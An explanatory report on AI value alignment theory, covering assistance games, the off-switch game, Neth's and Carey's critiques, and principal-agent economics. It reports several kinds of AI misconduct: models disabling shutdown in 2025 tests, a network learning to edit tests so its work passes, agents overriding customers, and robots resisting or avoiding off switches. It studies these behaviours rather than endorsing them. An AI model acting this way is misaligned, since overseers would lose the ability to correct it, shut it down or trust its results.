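A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. Suppose one coffee is good 80 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, and a person asks for the same coffee after a good cup and the other after a bad one. On her own, she will drink the worse coffee a quarter of the time, no matter how many cups she has. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last cup was good. It knows as much as if it had tasted every cup, so it can apply the best available learning strategy.

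Chan and colleagues show that assistance can work even if the human does not know her reward function. She must still have one, and the robot must know roughly how she learns.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a machine with the standards that suit its role instead of with a person's preferences. They point out that people who compare outputs for RLHF are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their ratings are weak evidence of what they would want for themselves. If so, RLHF already teaches models an approximate standard of conduct.

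For general assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, which is the part of CIRL they keep. It also leaves hard choices to her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm other people on her behalf, just as an accountant should refuse to falsify the books however much the client wants it. A CIRL robot, by contrast, gives weight to a stranger's interests only as far as the human does.

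*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats this criticism of preferences and adds that the training data stay fixed while users and the world change. Standards for a role also go out of date, and people disagree about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate them. Developers would still have to get the resulting standards into the machine.

### Handing a planner a goal and training a network

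The robot in CIRL is a planner. Its program contains a description of the game, a reward function with an unknown θ, and a procedure that searches for the best actions. If a designer replaced the reward function, the same procedure would search for the best actions under the new one. The designer may write down the wrong function, but it is clear what the robot is trying to maximize.

A large language model has no reward function that a designer can open and edit. Its behavior depends on a very large number of numerical weights. During reinforcement learning, the reward determines which behaviors the training algorithm strengthens, so it affects the weights only through the situations that come up in training. After training, the network runs without any reward.

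As a simplified example, suppose a network solves programming tasks honestly 95 percent of the time and otherwise edits the test that checks its work. Honest solutions earn an average reward of 0.6, because some of them fail, while edited tests always pass and earn 1. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each behavior by its reward, then rescales the frequencies to total 100 percent. The ratio of edited to honest attempts then grows by a factor of 1/0.6 every round, so editing accounts for about 40 percent of attempts after five rounds and about 90 percent after ten. Real algorithms adjust the weights in more complicated ways, but they also push toward the behavior that earns more reward.

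This is hidden action during training, because the trainer sees the test result but not how the network got it. If an inspector catches a fraction c of the edited tests and gives them zero reward, the average reward for editing falls to 1 − c, so editing stops spreading only if c is above 40 percent.

Even with perfect rewards, designers could not be sure what the network had learned. If the office robot is trained in a room where the items the human prefers are always in the nearest bin, "make what she prefers" and "use the nearest bin" earn the same reward in every session, so training gives no reason to favor the first over the second. If the robot learns the second, the error shows up only when someone moves the bins. AI researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization.

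Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that AI researchers use "reward" for several things, including how desirable a state is in itself, a signal that promotes learning, and a goal. In CIRL, reward is what the human values and the robot maximizes, while in RLHF it is a training signal. To get a CIRL robot by training, developers would have to reward behavior that looks like uncertainty about the human's goals and hope the network had actually become uncertain. Practical obstacles have also kept assistance games out of large-model training, as a later section explains.

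### What trained models have done

In reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system found it could score highly by circling a group of targets without ever finishing the race. In one sense this supports the second premise, since the system maximized what its designers rewarded. Their mistake was to reward points when they wanted it to race.

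Experiments with language models raise more doubt about whether designers installed the intended goal. In a test by Schlatter and colleagues, which Benavoli and colleagues describe, a model working through several tasks was warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some of the leading models of 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown and carried on working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message, which is surprising because models are supposed to give the system prompt priority.

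The test does not show that the models wanted to survive. A model might behave the same way if its training had strongly rewarded finishing tasks. Benavoli and colleagues interpret the result in roughly this way, saying that a system that maximizes utility will avoid shutdown if shutdown prevents it from completing the task. On either reading, the models acted outside the limits set by their instructions.

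Phelps and Ranson found another kind of conflict in a 2023 study, which they summarized in a comment on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their customer's objectives in a simple online shopping task, and GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier alignment training. The agents may therefore have been serving one principal, the company that trained them, at the expense of another, the customer. This conflict can't arise in CIRL because it has only one human.

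Spizzirri cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues as evidence that models acting as agents pursue misaligned objectives far more often than supervised evaluations suggest. The finding is a reason to distrust good results from supervised tests, though it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further, concluding from recent evidence that agents based on language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people to pursue them. But observers have to infer goals from behavior, and a goal of surviving is only one of several possible explanations for why a model disabled its shutdown. Another is the bias toward finishing tasks.

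### An employee, a teammate or something else

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish two degrees of strategic behavior. A system is weakly strategic if its stated reward function differs from what people value. The boat was weakly strategic, although it was not trying to work against anyone. A strongly strategic system could rewrite its own reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. Developers who wanted to correct such a system might have to "buy it out," as an employer may have to pay an employee to give up a contract that turned out badly. The system might also withhold information to keep them from rewriting its goals. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called this part of their analysis speculative, because nobody knew whether such systems would appear.

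The shutdown tests bring that category somewhat closer, since evading shutdown is one of the behaviors they had in mind. Their definition of weakly strategic systems also needs a small extension. It compares the stated reward function with human values, but what a trained network has learned to pursue can also differ from the stated reward. The office robot learned to use the nearest bin even though its reward function was flawless.

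A trained model therefore differs from both of the agents the report has described so far:

| | Salesperson | Trained model | CIRL robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its aims | Her life before the job | Training, which the developer controls in part | The definition of the game |
| Does the principal know its aims? | The theory assumes so | Only by inference from behavior | Yes, they are the principal's own |
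| What the reward does | Gives her a reason to work | Changes the network during training | Defines what the robot maximizes |
| Conflict of interest | Yes | Possible, of unknown size | None |

The model is more like the salesperson when it comes to conflict of interest. It may do things its principal would object to, and the principal can't see everything it does. For both reasons, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* recommends using economists' tools to study agents based on language models.

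The economic remedies carry over less well to AI. The shop owner could work out that e = b because she knew what the salesperson disliked and how much. A developer has no comparable knowledge of what a network pursues, if it pursues anything consistently, so the developer cannot calculate which incentive would change its behavior. Unlike an employer, however, a developer can retrain the agent, copy it, and test the copies in situations that look real.

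### Does the economics of agency make disaster less likely?

If machines are agents with aims of their own, economists may already know how badly delegating to them can go. Hanson argued in 2019 that the economic literature on delegation does not support fears of catastrophe. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a world in which machine learning gets ever better at pursuing easily measured goals, while influence-seeking systems spread until people lose control.

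Hanson wrote about agency rent, the extra that an agent earns, beyond the pay needed to hire it, because others cannot see everything it knows and does. He expected rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. He knew of no finding that smarter agents cause worse problems, other things being equal. Economists typically model agents as perfectly rational, and the losses in those models are still modest. He suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch would probably gain from having smarter advisers to choose from. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why.

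The shop example supports him. Suppose the salesperson is k times as able, so that effort e costs her e²/(2k), and r·σ² is 1 as before. The best share is then k/(k + 1), and the results are:

| Ability k | Best share | Surplus | Surplus if the owner could verify effort | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 4.55 | 5 | 0.45 |

The loss never exceeds 0.5, however able she becomes, while the surplus keeps growing.

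But the owner in this model knows everything the salesperson could do. Suppose she can also invent sales, at the same cost to herself as making real ones, and the owner has never thought of this. Each fake sale counts toward x and later costs the owner one unit in refunds. With the same contracts as before, greater ability now makes the outcome much worse: the total surplus is about −0.4 when k is 1 and about −8.7 when k is 10.

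The second calculation is no better as evidence about AI than the first, because its result follows almost directly from the assumption that the owner overlooked something. This dependence on assumptions is the main weakness of Hanson's inference. Agency models nearly always assume that the principal knows which actions are possible, while many fears about advanced AI concern actions nobody anticipated. The models also seldom have a principal who is less capable than the agent, and they usually assume that a court will enforce the contract. Rents measure only what an agent gains from the job, but much of the harm in Christiano's scenario comes from what the agent later does with the money or influence.

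Hanson could answer that real employers overlook things all the time and that employment rarely ends in catastrophe. This is a fair point about people, whose abilities don't differ much from their employers', but it is weaker for machines that might be far more capable than anyone supervising them.

Economists could still help estimate how large AI agents' rents might be. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring should raise them. Competition should lower them, because a developer can copy a program far more cheaply than an employer can train another worker. But Hanson lists easy coordination among agents as a factor that worsens agency problems, and copies of the same program may coordinate very easily.

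## The off-switch game: deference derived from the value of information

A salesperson who invents sales has a reason to keep her employer from intervening. A robot that wants only what the human wants has no such reason, but it might still resist if it were sure it knew better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the off-switch game to work out when such a robot would let a human stop it.

A robot doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot that is certain it should fetch coffee does better by its own measure if nobody can switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to solve this problem by adjusting the robot's utility function. At best, they got a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

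### Three moves and their payoffs

Suppose a household robot is thinking of throwing out some boxes in the garage. Let U be what this is worth to the human, compared with the robot doing nothing. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value U might take. The robot moves first and has three options. It can throw out the boxes without asking, an option that stands for any way of bypassing the human, including disabling its off switch. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off.

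| Robot's move | If she would let it go ahead | If she would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff. Waiting is deference, since the robot leaves to her a decision it could have made alone.

Suppose the boxes are junk with probability 0.7, and clearing them out is worth +10. With probability 0.3 they contain things the human wants, and losing them is worth −20. Acting yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits and the human is rational, she approves when the boxes are junk and stops the robot when they are not, so waiting yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The incentive to wait, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, here 7 − 1 = 6.

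An ordinary planner would miss this gain. In a Markov decision process, a planner that is unsure of its reward function can replace the possible rewards with their average without changing its behavior, so it would treat the action as worth 1 and take it. That shortcut works only if the planner can never learn more about the reward. In the off-switch game it can learn more, because whether the human presses the switch is evidence about U.

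### Why waiting for a rational human is never worse

By Theorem 1, waiting is never worse than either alternative if the human is rational. If the robot also thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

The first part follows from comparing the moves at each possible value of U. If U is positive, she lets the robot go ahead, so waiting yields the same as acting and more than switching off. If U is negative, she stops it, so waiting yields the same as switching off and more than acting. If U is zero, all three moves yield the same. Since waiting yields at least as much as either alternative at every value of U, it also yields at least as much on average.

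The second part depends on how much waiting gains over each alternative. Waiting beats acting by the expected harm she prevents, which is 0.3 × 20 = 6 in the garage, and beats switching off by the expected benefit the robot still delivers, which is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

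The robot's confidence affects only the size of its incentive to ask. If it is 99 percent sure that the boxes are junk, acting yields an expected 9.7 and asking first yields 9.9, so it should still ask, though it gains only 0.2.

### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the boxes are junk or not. She approves good clear-outs with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so waiting yields

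0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e.

Acting still yields 1, so waiting is best as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 percent. The robot should ask someone who is wrong two times in five. This tolerance shrinks quickly as the robot becomes surer of the answer:

| Chance the boxes are junk | Act | Wait, human never errs | Incentive to wait | Error rate at which waiting stops being best |
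|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | 3 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the first two rows the robot's alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, and in the others it is to act.

The last row illustrates a corollary in the paper. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so waiting is optimal only if she never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot sometimes shouldn't wait for the human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. They add that a robot which knows the human's preferences perfectly may still need a switch, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't.

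In their own model, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that she lets the robot go ahead is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

This has the same form as the Boltzmann model of choice, but here a larger β means a less reliable person. At β = 0 she is always right, and as β grows her choices approach a coin flip. With β = 5, she wrongly stops the robot about 12 percent of the time when the item is junk, but wrongly lets it go ahead less than 2 percent of the time when she wants the item. Waiting then yields about 6.06 in the garage.

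Theorem 2 covers robots whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The proof uses a standard fact about normal distributions: for a smooth function f, the average of U·f(U) equals μ times the average of f(U), plus σ² times the average slope of f. Put her policy π in place of f and this gives the value of waiting. Subtracting the value of the better alternative, which is μ or 0, leaves

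Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The second term is what the robot would lose if its best guess were overruled just as often by chance. The first term can offset this loss. It is large when the robot is very uncertain about U and her approval rises steeply with U. If her approval doesn't rise with U on average, the first term is zero or negative, and the robot never gains by waiting.

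For numbers, take a human who misjudges U by a normally distributed error with standard deviation τ and approves whenever her estimate is positive. Let the robot expect the action to be worth 10:

| Robot's uncertainty σ | Her error τ | First term | Second term | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.42 | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.39 | 1.86 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.20 | 2.40 | −0.20 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.46 | 3.27 | 3.18 |

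In the third row, the robot knows about as much as the human does and acts without asking her. In the fourth row, it knows less and waits, although her judgment is no better.

### What too much uncertainty costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue against making every robot as uncertain as possible, using the example of a designer who programs robots for customers she has never met. The customers' values of U follow a normal distribution, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of her own value. The designer can make the robot less certain by programming it to treat these estimates as noisier than they are.

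"The Off-Switch Game" computes the average payoff at different levels of uncertainty and finds it highest when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies. With more uncertainty, the robot's incentive to defer to the human keeps growing, but the payoff falls, and it falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. A robot that gives the evidence too little weight can't tell which action to propose, so the human spends her time rejecting bad suggestions.

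The garage example also shows this loss if the human errs a quarter of the time. Suppose the evidence supports a 90 percent chance that the boxes are junk. Acting is then worth 7 and waiting 6.25. If the designer has made the robot too timid, so that it puts the chance at 70 percent, it waits and loses 0.75. Overconfidence is worse here. If the evidence supports 70 percent and the robot believes 90, it acts and gets 1 instead of the 3.75 it would get by waiting.

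### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning behind Theorem 1 "exactly analogous" to the theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 article that later writers neglected.

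Good compared two ways of choosing from a fixed list of actions. You can choose now, or you can first learn the answer to some question and then choose. Let E stand for each possible answer. Learning first is worth

Σ P(E) × (expected utility of the best action given E),

and Good proved that this is at least as much as the expected utility of the best action now. The proof is short. Whatever you would choose now, you could also choose after every answer, and averaged over the answers this would give exactly what it gives now. If instead you pick the best action after each answer, you do at least as well every time. You do strictly better if some answer would make you change your mind to something better.

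The robot can throw out the boxes or switch off, and the question is whether the human would approve. If she is rational, a yes means that U is at least zero, so the robot should go ahead, and a no means that U is negative, so it should switch off. Asking and then acting on the answer is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, the same as waiting. The first part of Theorem 1 is Good's inequality applied to this question, and the second part is the case in which an answer could change the robot's choice.

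Statisticians had also studied how to rank sources of information. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) showed that experiments for deciding between two hypotheses can be compared using only their rates of the two kinds of error. In the garage example, the hypotheses are "junk" and "not junk," and the errors are stopping a good clear-out and allowing a bad one. The formula 7 − 13e is the special case in which both error rates equal e.

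This argument assumes that the robot can ask without burdening the human. If asking lowers the human's payoff by c, through lost time and annoyance, the robot in the garage should ask only when c is below 6, and a robot that is 99 percent sure should ask only when c is below 0.2. Benavoli and colleagues proved that once messages carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that someone who values her role as supervisor should not penalize the robot for sending messages.

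For the robot to defer, it must also have no better source of information than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as a limitation that the human's choice about the switch is the only evidence the robot can get. If the robot could open the boxes and work out whether she would want the contents, it might disable the switch, look, and then decide. A perfect look inside is worth 7, the same as asking her, and if she makes mistakes it is worth more than asking.

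### Replacing the human with a sensor

If Theorem 1 is an instance of Good's theorem, the human may matter only as a source of information. We can test this by replacing her with a device. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a frozen lake. Crossing is worth +10 if the ice holds, which has probability 0.7, and −20 if it breaks. A sensor on the shore measures the ice and locks the robot's wheels if it is too thin. The robot can cross at once, switch itself off, or drive up to the sensor and cross only if its wheels stay unlocked.

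The arithmetic is the same as in the garage. Crossing at once yields 1, switching off yields 0, and deferring to the sensor yields 7. The robot therefore has an incentive of 6 to leave the sensor working, even though the sensor has no preferences, does not employ the robot and contains no information about the value of parcels.

Suppose instead that the human owns the robot and everything in the garage, but answers by tossing a coin, so her answer gives the robot no information. Waiting yields half of what acting yields, which is 0.5, so the robot is better off acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that if she approves with a fixed probability p that doesn't depend on U, waiting is worth p times the expected value of acting, which can never exceed the better of acting and switching off.

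| Who or what decides | Does the robot act on its behalf? | Does the decision track U? | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Ice sensor | No | Yes | 7 |
| Human tossing a coin | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Lightning that strikes half the time | No | No | 0.5 |

The incentive to defer fails in the coin-tossing case because the decision is independent of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the case as treating the human as an ordinary part of the environment, which suggests that it matters whether the robot sees her as a fellow player. But the sensor is an ordinary part of the environment too.

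Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, arrived at a formula that makes this explicit for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. The value of waiting is

If the robot defers to the human, its expected payoff is the average gain when U, the action's value to the human, is positive, multiplied by the chance that U is positive and the human approves the action, minus the average loss when U is negative, multiplied by the chance that U is negative and the human approves the action anyway.

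The robot needs only five numbers to choose among its three moves, and none of them describes its relationship to whoever is deciding. Replacing a person with a sensor that has the same error rates would therefore not change its choice.

Wängberg and colleagues nevertheless call the game non-cooperative. They represent a fallible human as someone who maximizes her utility with some probability and otherwise minimizes it, which makes her the robot's opponent in the second case. This does not bring back the conflict of interest that economists study, because the opponent is only a mathematical way of describing mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues object that real people who choose badly are not trying to make themselves worse off.

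So the agency relationship contributes only one thing to the model: it specifies whose utility U measures. This matters because an engineer can build an instrument to check whether ice will hold, but a person is usually the best source on whether she wants to keep her old letters. Even the sensor depends indirectly on a person's preferences, since somebody had to decide that a lost parcel counts as −20. The proof uses nothing else from the relationship. As in CIRL generally, there is no wage and no conflict of interest, and the robot has no duty to obey. It defers to the human because she is well informed, just as it defers to the sensor.

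Good's theorem alone would not have suggested the model, because it does not show that a person's use of an off switch can be information about what a machine should be trying to do. That insight came from the idea behind CIRL, that a robot has to learn its goal, and contract theory does not supply it.

### Would a robot want to learn?

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that uncertainty about human preferences does not guarantee deference. He assumes for the sake of argument that future AI systems will follow the kind of decision rules philosophers study, although nothing in current systems obviously corresponds to one. His first objection is that such a system might not value learning.

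Good's theorem assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility. Some philosophers and economists defend rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, and designers might want a cautious robot to follow one. People who follow these rules sometimes refuse free information, because it might be misleading. Agents with imprecise probabilities can also refuse it, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result doesn't carry over to them under the plausible decision theories now available.

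The theorem also assumes the robot is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, by conditionalization. Neth doubts any real machine could be certain of this. Updating is NP-hard even when done approximately, which means computer scientists know of no fast general method. A sufficiently advanced machine would also know that it is a physical system that can malfunction. Neth adds that any chance of a wrong update, however small, creates some situation in which an expected-utility maximizer should turn down free information.

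This objection has less force in the off-switch game than against Good's theorem in general. The proof of Theorem 1 compared the moves at each value of U, and waiting for a rational human was never worse. A rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes will still prefer an option that is at least as good in every case. As Neth acknowledges in a note, the robot also doesn't have to update anything if the human's answer takes effect automatically, as it does when she presses a switch that cuts the power. In that case, the robot's reason not to defer is that the answer may be wrong. Aversion to information matters only if the robot hears her answer and then decides for itself.

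Attitudes to risk do matter once she can be wrong. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule called risk-weighted expected utility, which starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by a weighted probability of getting it. If the weight is the square of the probability, acting in the garage is worth −20 + 30 × 0.7² = −5.3. Waiting is worth 4.9 if she is always right. If she errs a quarter of the time, the chance of avoiding the worst outcome is 0.925 and the chance of the best is 0.525, so waiting is worth −20 + 20 × 0.925² + 10 × 0.525², or about −0.13. Switching off is worth 0, so the robot switches itself off instead of deferring to her, a failure to defer that few people would find alarming.

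Benavoli and colleagues studied the computational worry with 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's utility from 30 noisy preferences and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. Three methods of approximate updating, of increasing accuracy, led to similar decisions. A fourth method, which kept a single best estimate and no measure of uncertainty, never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot should be approximately Bayesian if it can't be exactly so. The results are somewhat reassuring about typical behavior, at least where people err in the way the robot's model assumes. But Neth wants a guarantee, and the simulations don't address his point that some situations will defeat any approximation.

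### Would it learn what she really wants?

Neth's second objection applies even to a robot that satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem. In an example he adapts from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent.

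In Russell's original version, Rob is less confident and thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60. Booking is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18, and the same calculation shows that Rob should ask as long as Alice is wrong less than about 31 percent of the time. But Neth can also make Rob more confident, and for any error rate above zero, a confident enough Rob stops asking.

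Errors of 1 percent are easy to imagine. Rob might mishear her, she might lie, or she might deceive herself about what she wants. A designer could program Rob to believe that people never mislead anyone, but a machine that understood people so poorly would be bad at many jobs, and Neth doubts anyone would use it for important work.

Good's theorem still holds here, because deferring differs from learning. A robot that learns Alice's answer keeps both options afterwards, whereas a robot that defers must do as she says. The garage shows how far the two can diverge:

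| Chance that she answers wrongly | Defer to her | Hear her answer, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −4.7 | 5.7 |

The right-hand column never falls below 1, the value of acting without asking. At 0.9 she is wrong so reliably that the robot gains by doing the opposite of what she says. The value of information gives the robot a reason to listen to her, and a reason to obey her only when her answers are good enough that the robot, having listened, would choose to do as she says. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to evidence that is itself uncertain, but the guarantee applies only to the right-hand column.

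One reply to Neth is that a robot should not defer to someone who is probably wrong, such as the toddler in the car. He agrees that this looks reasonable when the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the point of the off-switch game was that designers find it hard to write down the right reward function, and writing down the right initial beliefs about people's preferences is presumably just as hard. Suppose the boxes are junk with probability 0.7, the robot starts out 99 percent sure they are junk, and the human errs 5 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it throws out the boxes. At the true probability, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 6.35.

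A stronger reply concerns the kind of mistakes people make. Neth's Alice is wrong equally often whether the hotel is worth 1 to her or 90. The human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model is mostly wrong when little is at stake, so the mistakes do little harm. Suppose Alice misjudges the value of the hotel by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. She then gives the wrong answer about 7 percent of the time, far above Neth's threshold, but asking is still worth about 40.1 and Rob still asks. This makes the hotel example less worrying, but it doesn't help with lies, which may well be more common when the stakes are high, or with decisions too complicated for people to judge. In Neth's most serious case, which is of the second kind, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange, is quite sure people will think it worthwhile, and goes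 ahead without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never claimed that deference holds for every kind of human, and their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it fails. Neth's criticism therefore applies less to their mathematics than to the hope, which he attributes to Russell, of building provably beneficial machines. He thinks this hope faces a dilemma, because assumptions strong enough to allow interesting proofs may be false of real machines, while weaker ones that are more likely to be true prove little. Even the assumption that the human is perfectly rational may be too weak, since *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* describes cases in which a robot with private information still avoids shutdown.

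Designers could avoid the dilemma by giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, as Benavoli and colleagues suggest, instead of deriving deference from uncertainty. No amount of success at other tasks could then outweigh disobeying the instruction, and the robot's initial beliefs about the boxes or the hotel would make no difference to whether it stops. But the robot would stop for the toddler too, because its designer ranked obedience first regardless of what the human knows. Benavoli and colleagues concede that it would be hard for a machine to learn this kind of preference from data about people's choices.

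## Where deference fails, and what the economics of delegated authority adds

The garage robot waits for its owner because it has not ruled out the truth about her, it can still learn from her, she knows everything it knows, and it serves nobody else. Researchers have dropped each of these assumptions in turn. In most cases, they found that a robot that wants only what is best for people, or thinks it does, can still have a reason to ignore an order or an off switch. Economists have asked since the 1950s who should decide when two parties know different things, and they reached some of the same results by another route.

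### A robot with the wrong model of its owner

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders. In each round, a simulated human orders one of ten actions, and the robot can then take any of the ten. As in the navigation task that tested CIRL, an action's value to her is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to infer the weights, θ. Here the features are ten random numbers. The robot's only evidence is her orders, which are sometimes wrong, mostly when little is at stake.

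If the robot's model of her is right, its best policy is to work out the average θ given her orders so far and take the action that scores highest at that average. Milli and colleagues proved that, on average, this robot never does worse than one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if she never makes mistakes. Eventually the robot's estimate of her tastes is good enough to detect a mistake, and from then on it obeys only when her order is the best of the ten. A careless human eventually gains the most from such a robot, but she waits longer for the gain because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

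This changes if the robot's list of features is incomplete. Suppose a café robot thinks customers care only about how strong their coffee is, and a customer orders medium because it is the only decaf. The robot expects her to prefer the strong coffee if she likes strength and the weak one if she doesn't. No preference it can represent makes medium the single best choice, so it treats her order as a slip and brings something else.

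With ten actions and one visible feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can ever look best, so the robot would treat an order to take any of the other eight as a mistake. Adding features lets the robot make sense of more orders. In the simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still reached the full gain once they learned to ignore those features. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

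Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to check whether its model is missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the orders it has received most probable, so it will follow any first order that some set of weights could explain. It can therefore obey for ten rounds and check whether it would have followed each order had that order been the first. If too many orders fail this test, its model is probably missing features, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and barely reduced them when none were.

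On Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell drew a rule of thumb from this work. If designers think they have identified the features that matter, as they perhaps have for a self-driving car, the robot should weigh its own judgment against the human's. Otherwise it should obey, at least for a long initial period. He conceded that behavior alone cannot always show whether a puzzling order comes from the human's mistake or a gap in the robot's model.

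### Faults that the robot cannot see

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a check like this fails if the fault lies elsewhere. Suppose the café robot can't tell decaf from regular and records both as "coffee." It predicts every order perfectly, passes the check, and then serves regular coffee forever. Carey pointed out that if the robot misread shutting down in the same way, it could ignore shutdown instructions forever.

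His main example is a sign error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with both values of θ equally likely. One robot in ten has a programming error that makes it read the −50 as +54. A faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. This loses 50 in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other game can yield more than 2, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, and the human would be better off without the robot.

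Adding an off switch does not help, because a robot that expects a payoff of 54 from carrying on has no reason to stop. A robot that has learned its goal from a human can therefore resist her as firmly as one that was certain of its goal from the start.

Carey then supposed that programmers hard-code the robot to stop when told. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. Sound robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the state in which the switch works if it can, and the average then becomes negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing makes it indifferent to shutdown, but this works only if avoiding the switch reduces its reward. If the robot could gain slightly by using the switch's parts for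 something else, it would do so.

Whether the robot is worse than nothing depends on Carey's numbers, but its indifference to the switch does not. If the worst outcome were −20 instead of −50, the average would be positive even without a switch. Deference theorems assume that the robot has no such fault, yet faults like this are the main reason people want a switch. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program were badly flawed. He also recommends giving the robot a slight incentive to keep the module. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not supply one.

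We can locate these faults with the five numbers from Wängberg and colleagues. A robot should act without asking if its owner would lose more by blocking good actions than she would gain by preventing bad ones. In the garage, an owner who approves everything is right 70 percent of the time, and asking her and acting without asking are both worth 1. An owner who catches every bad clear-out but blocks half of the good ones is right 65 percent of the time, yet asking her is worth 3.5. The robot therefore needs to know how often she errs in each direction and how much value each kind of error loses.

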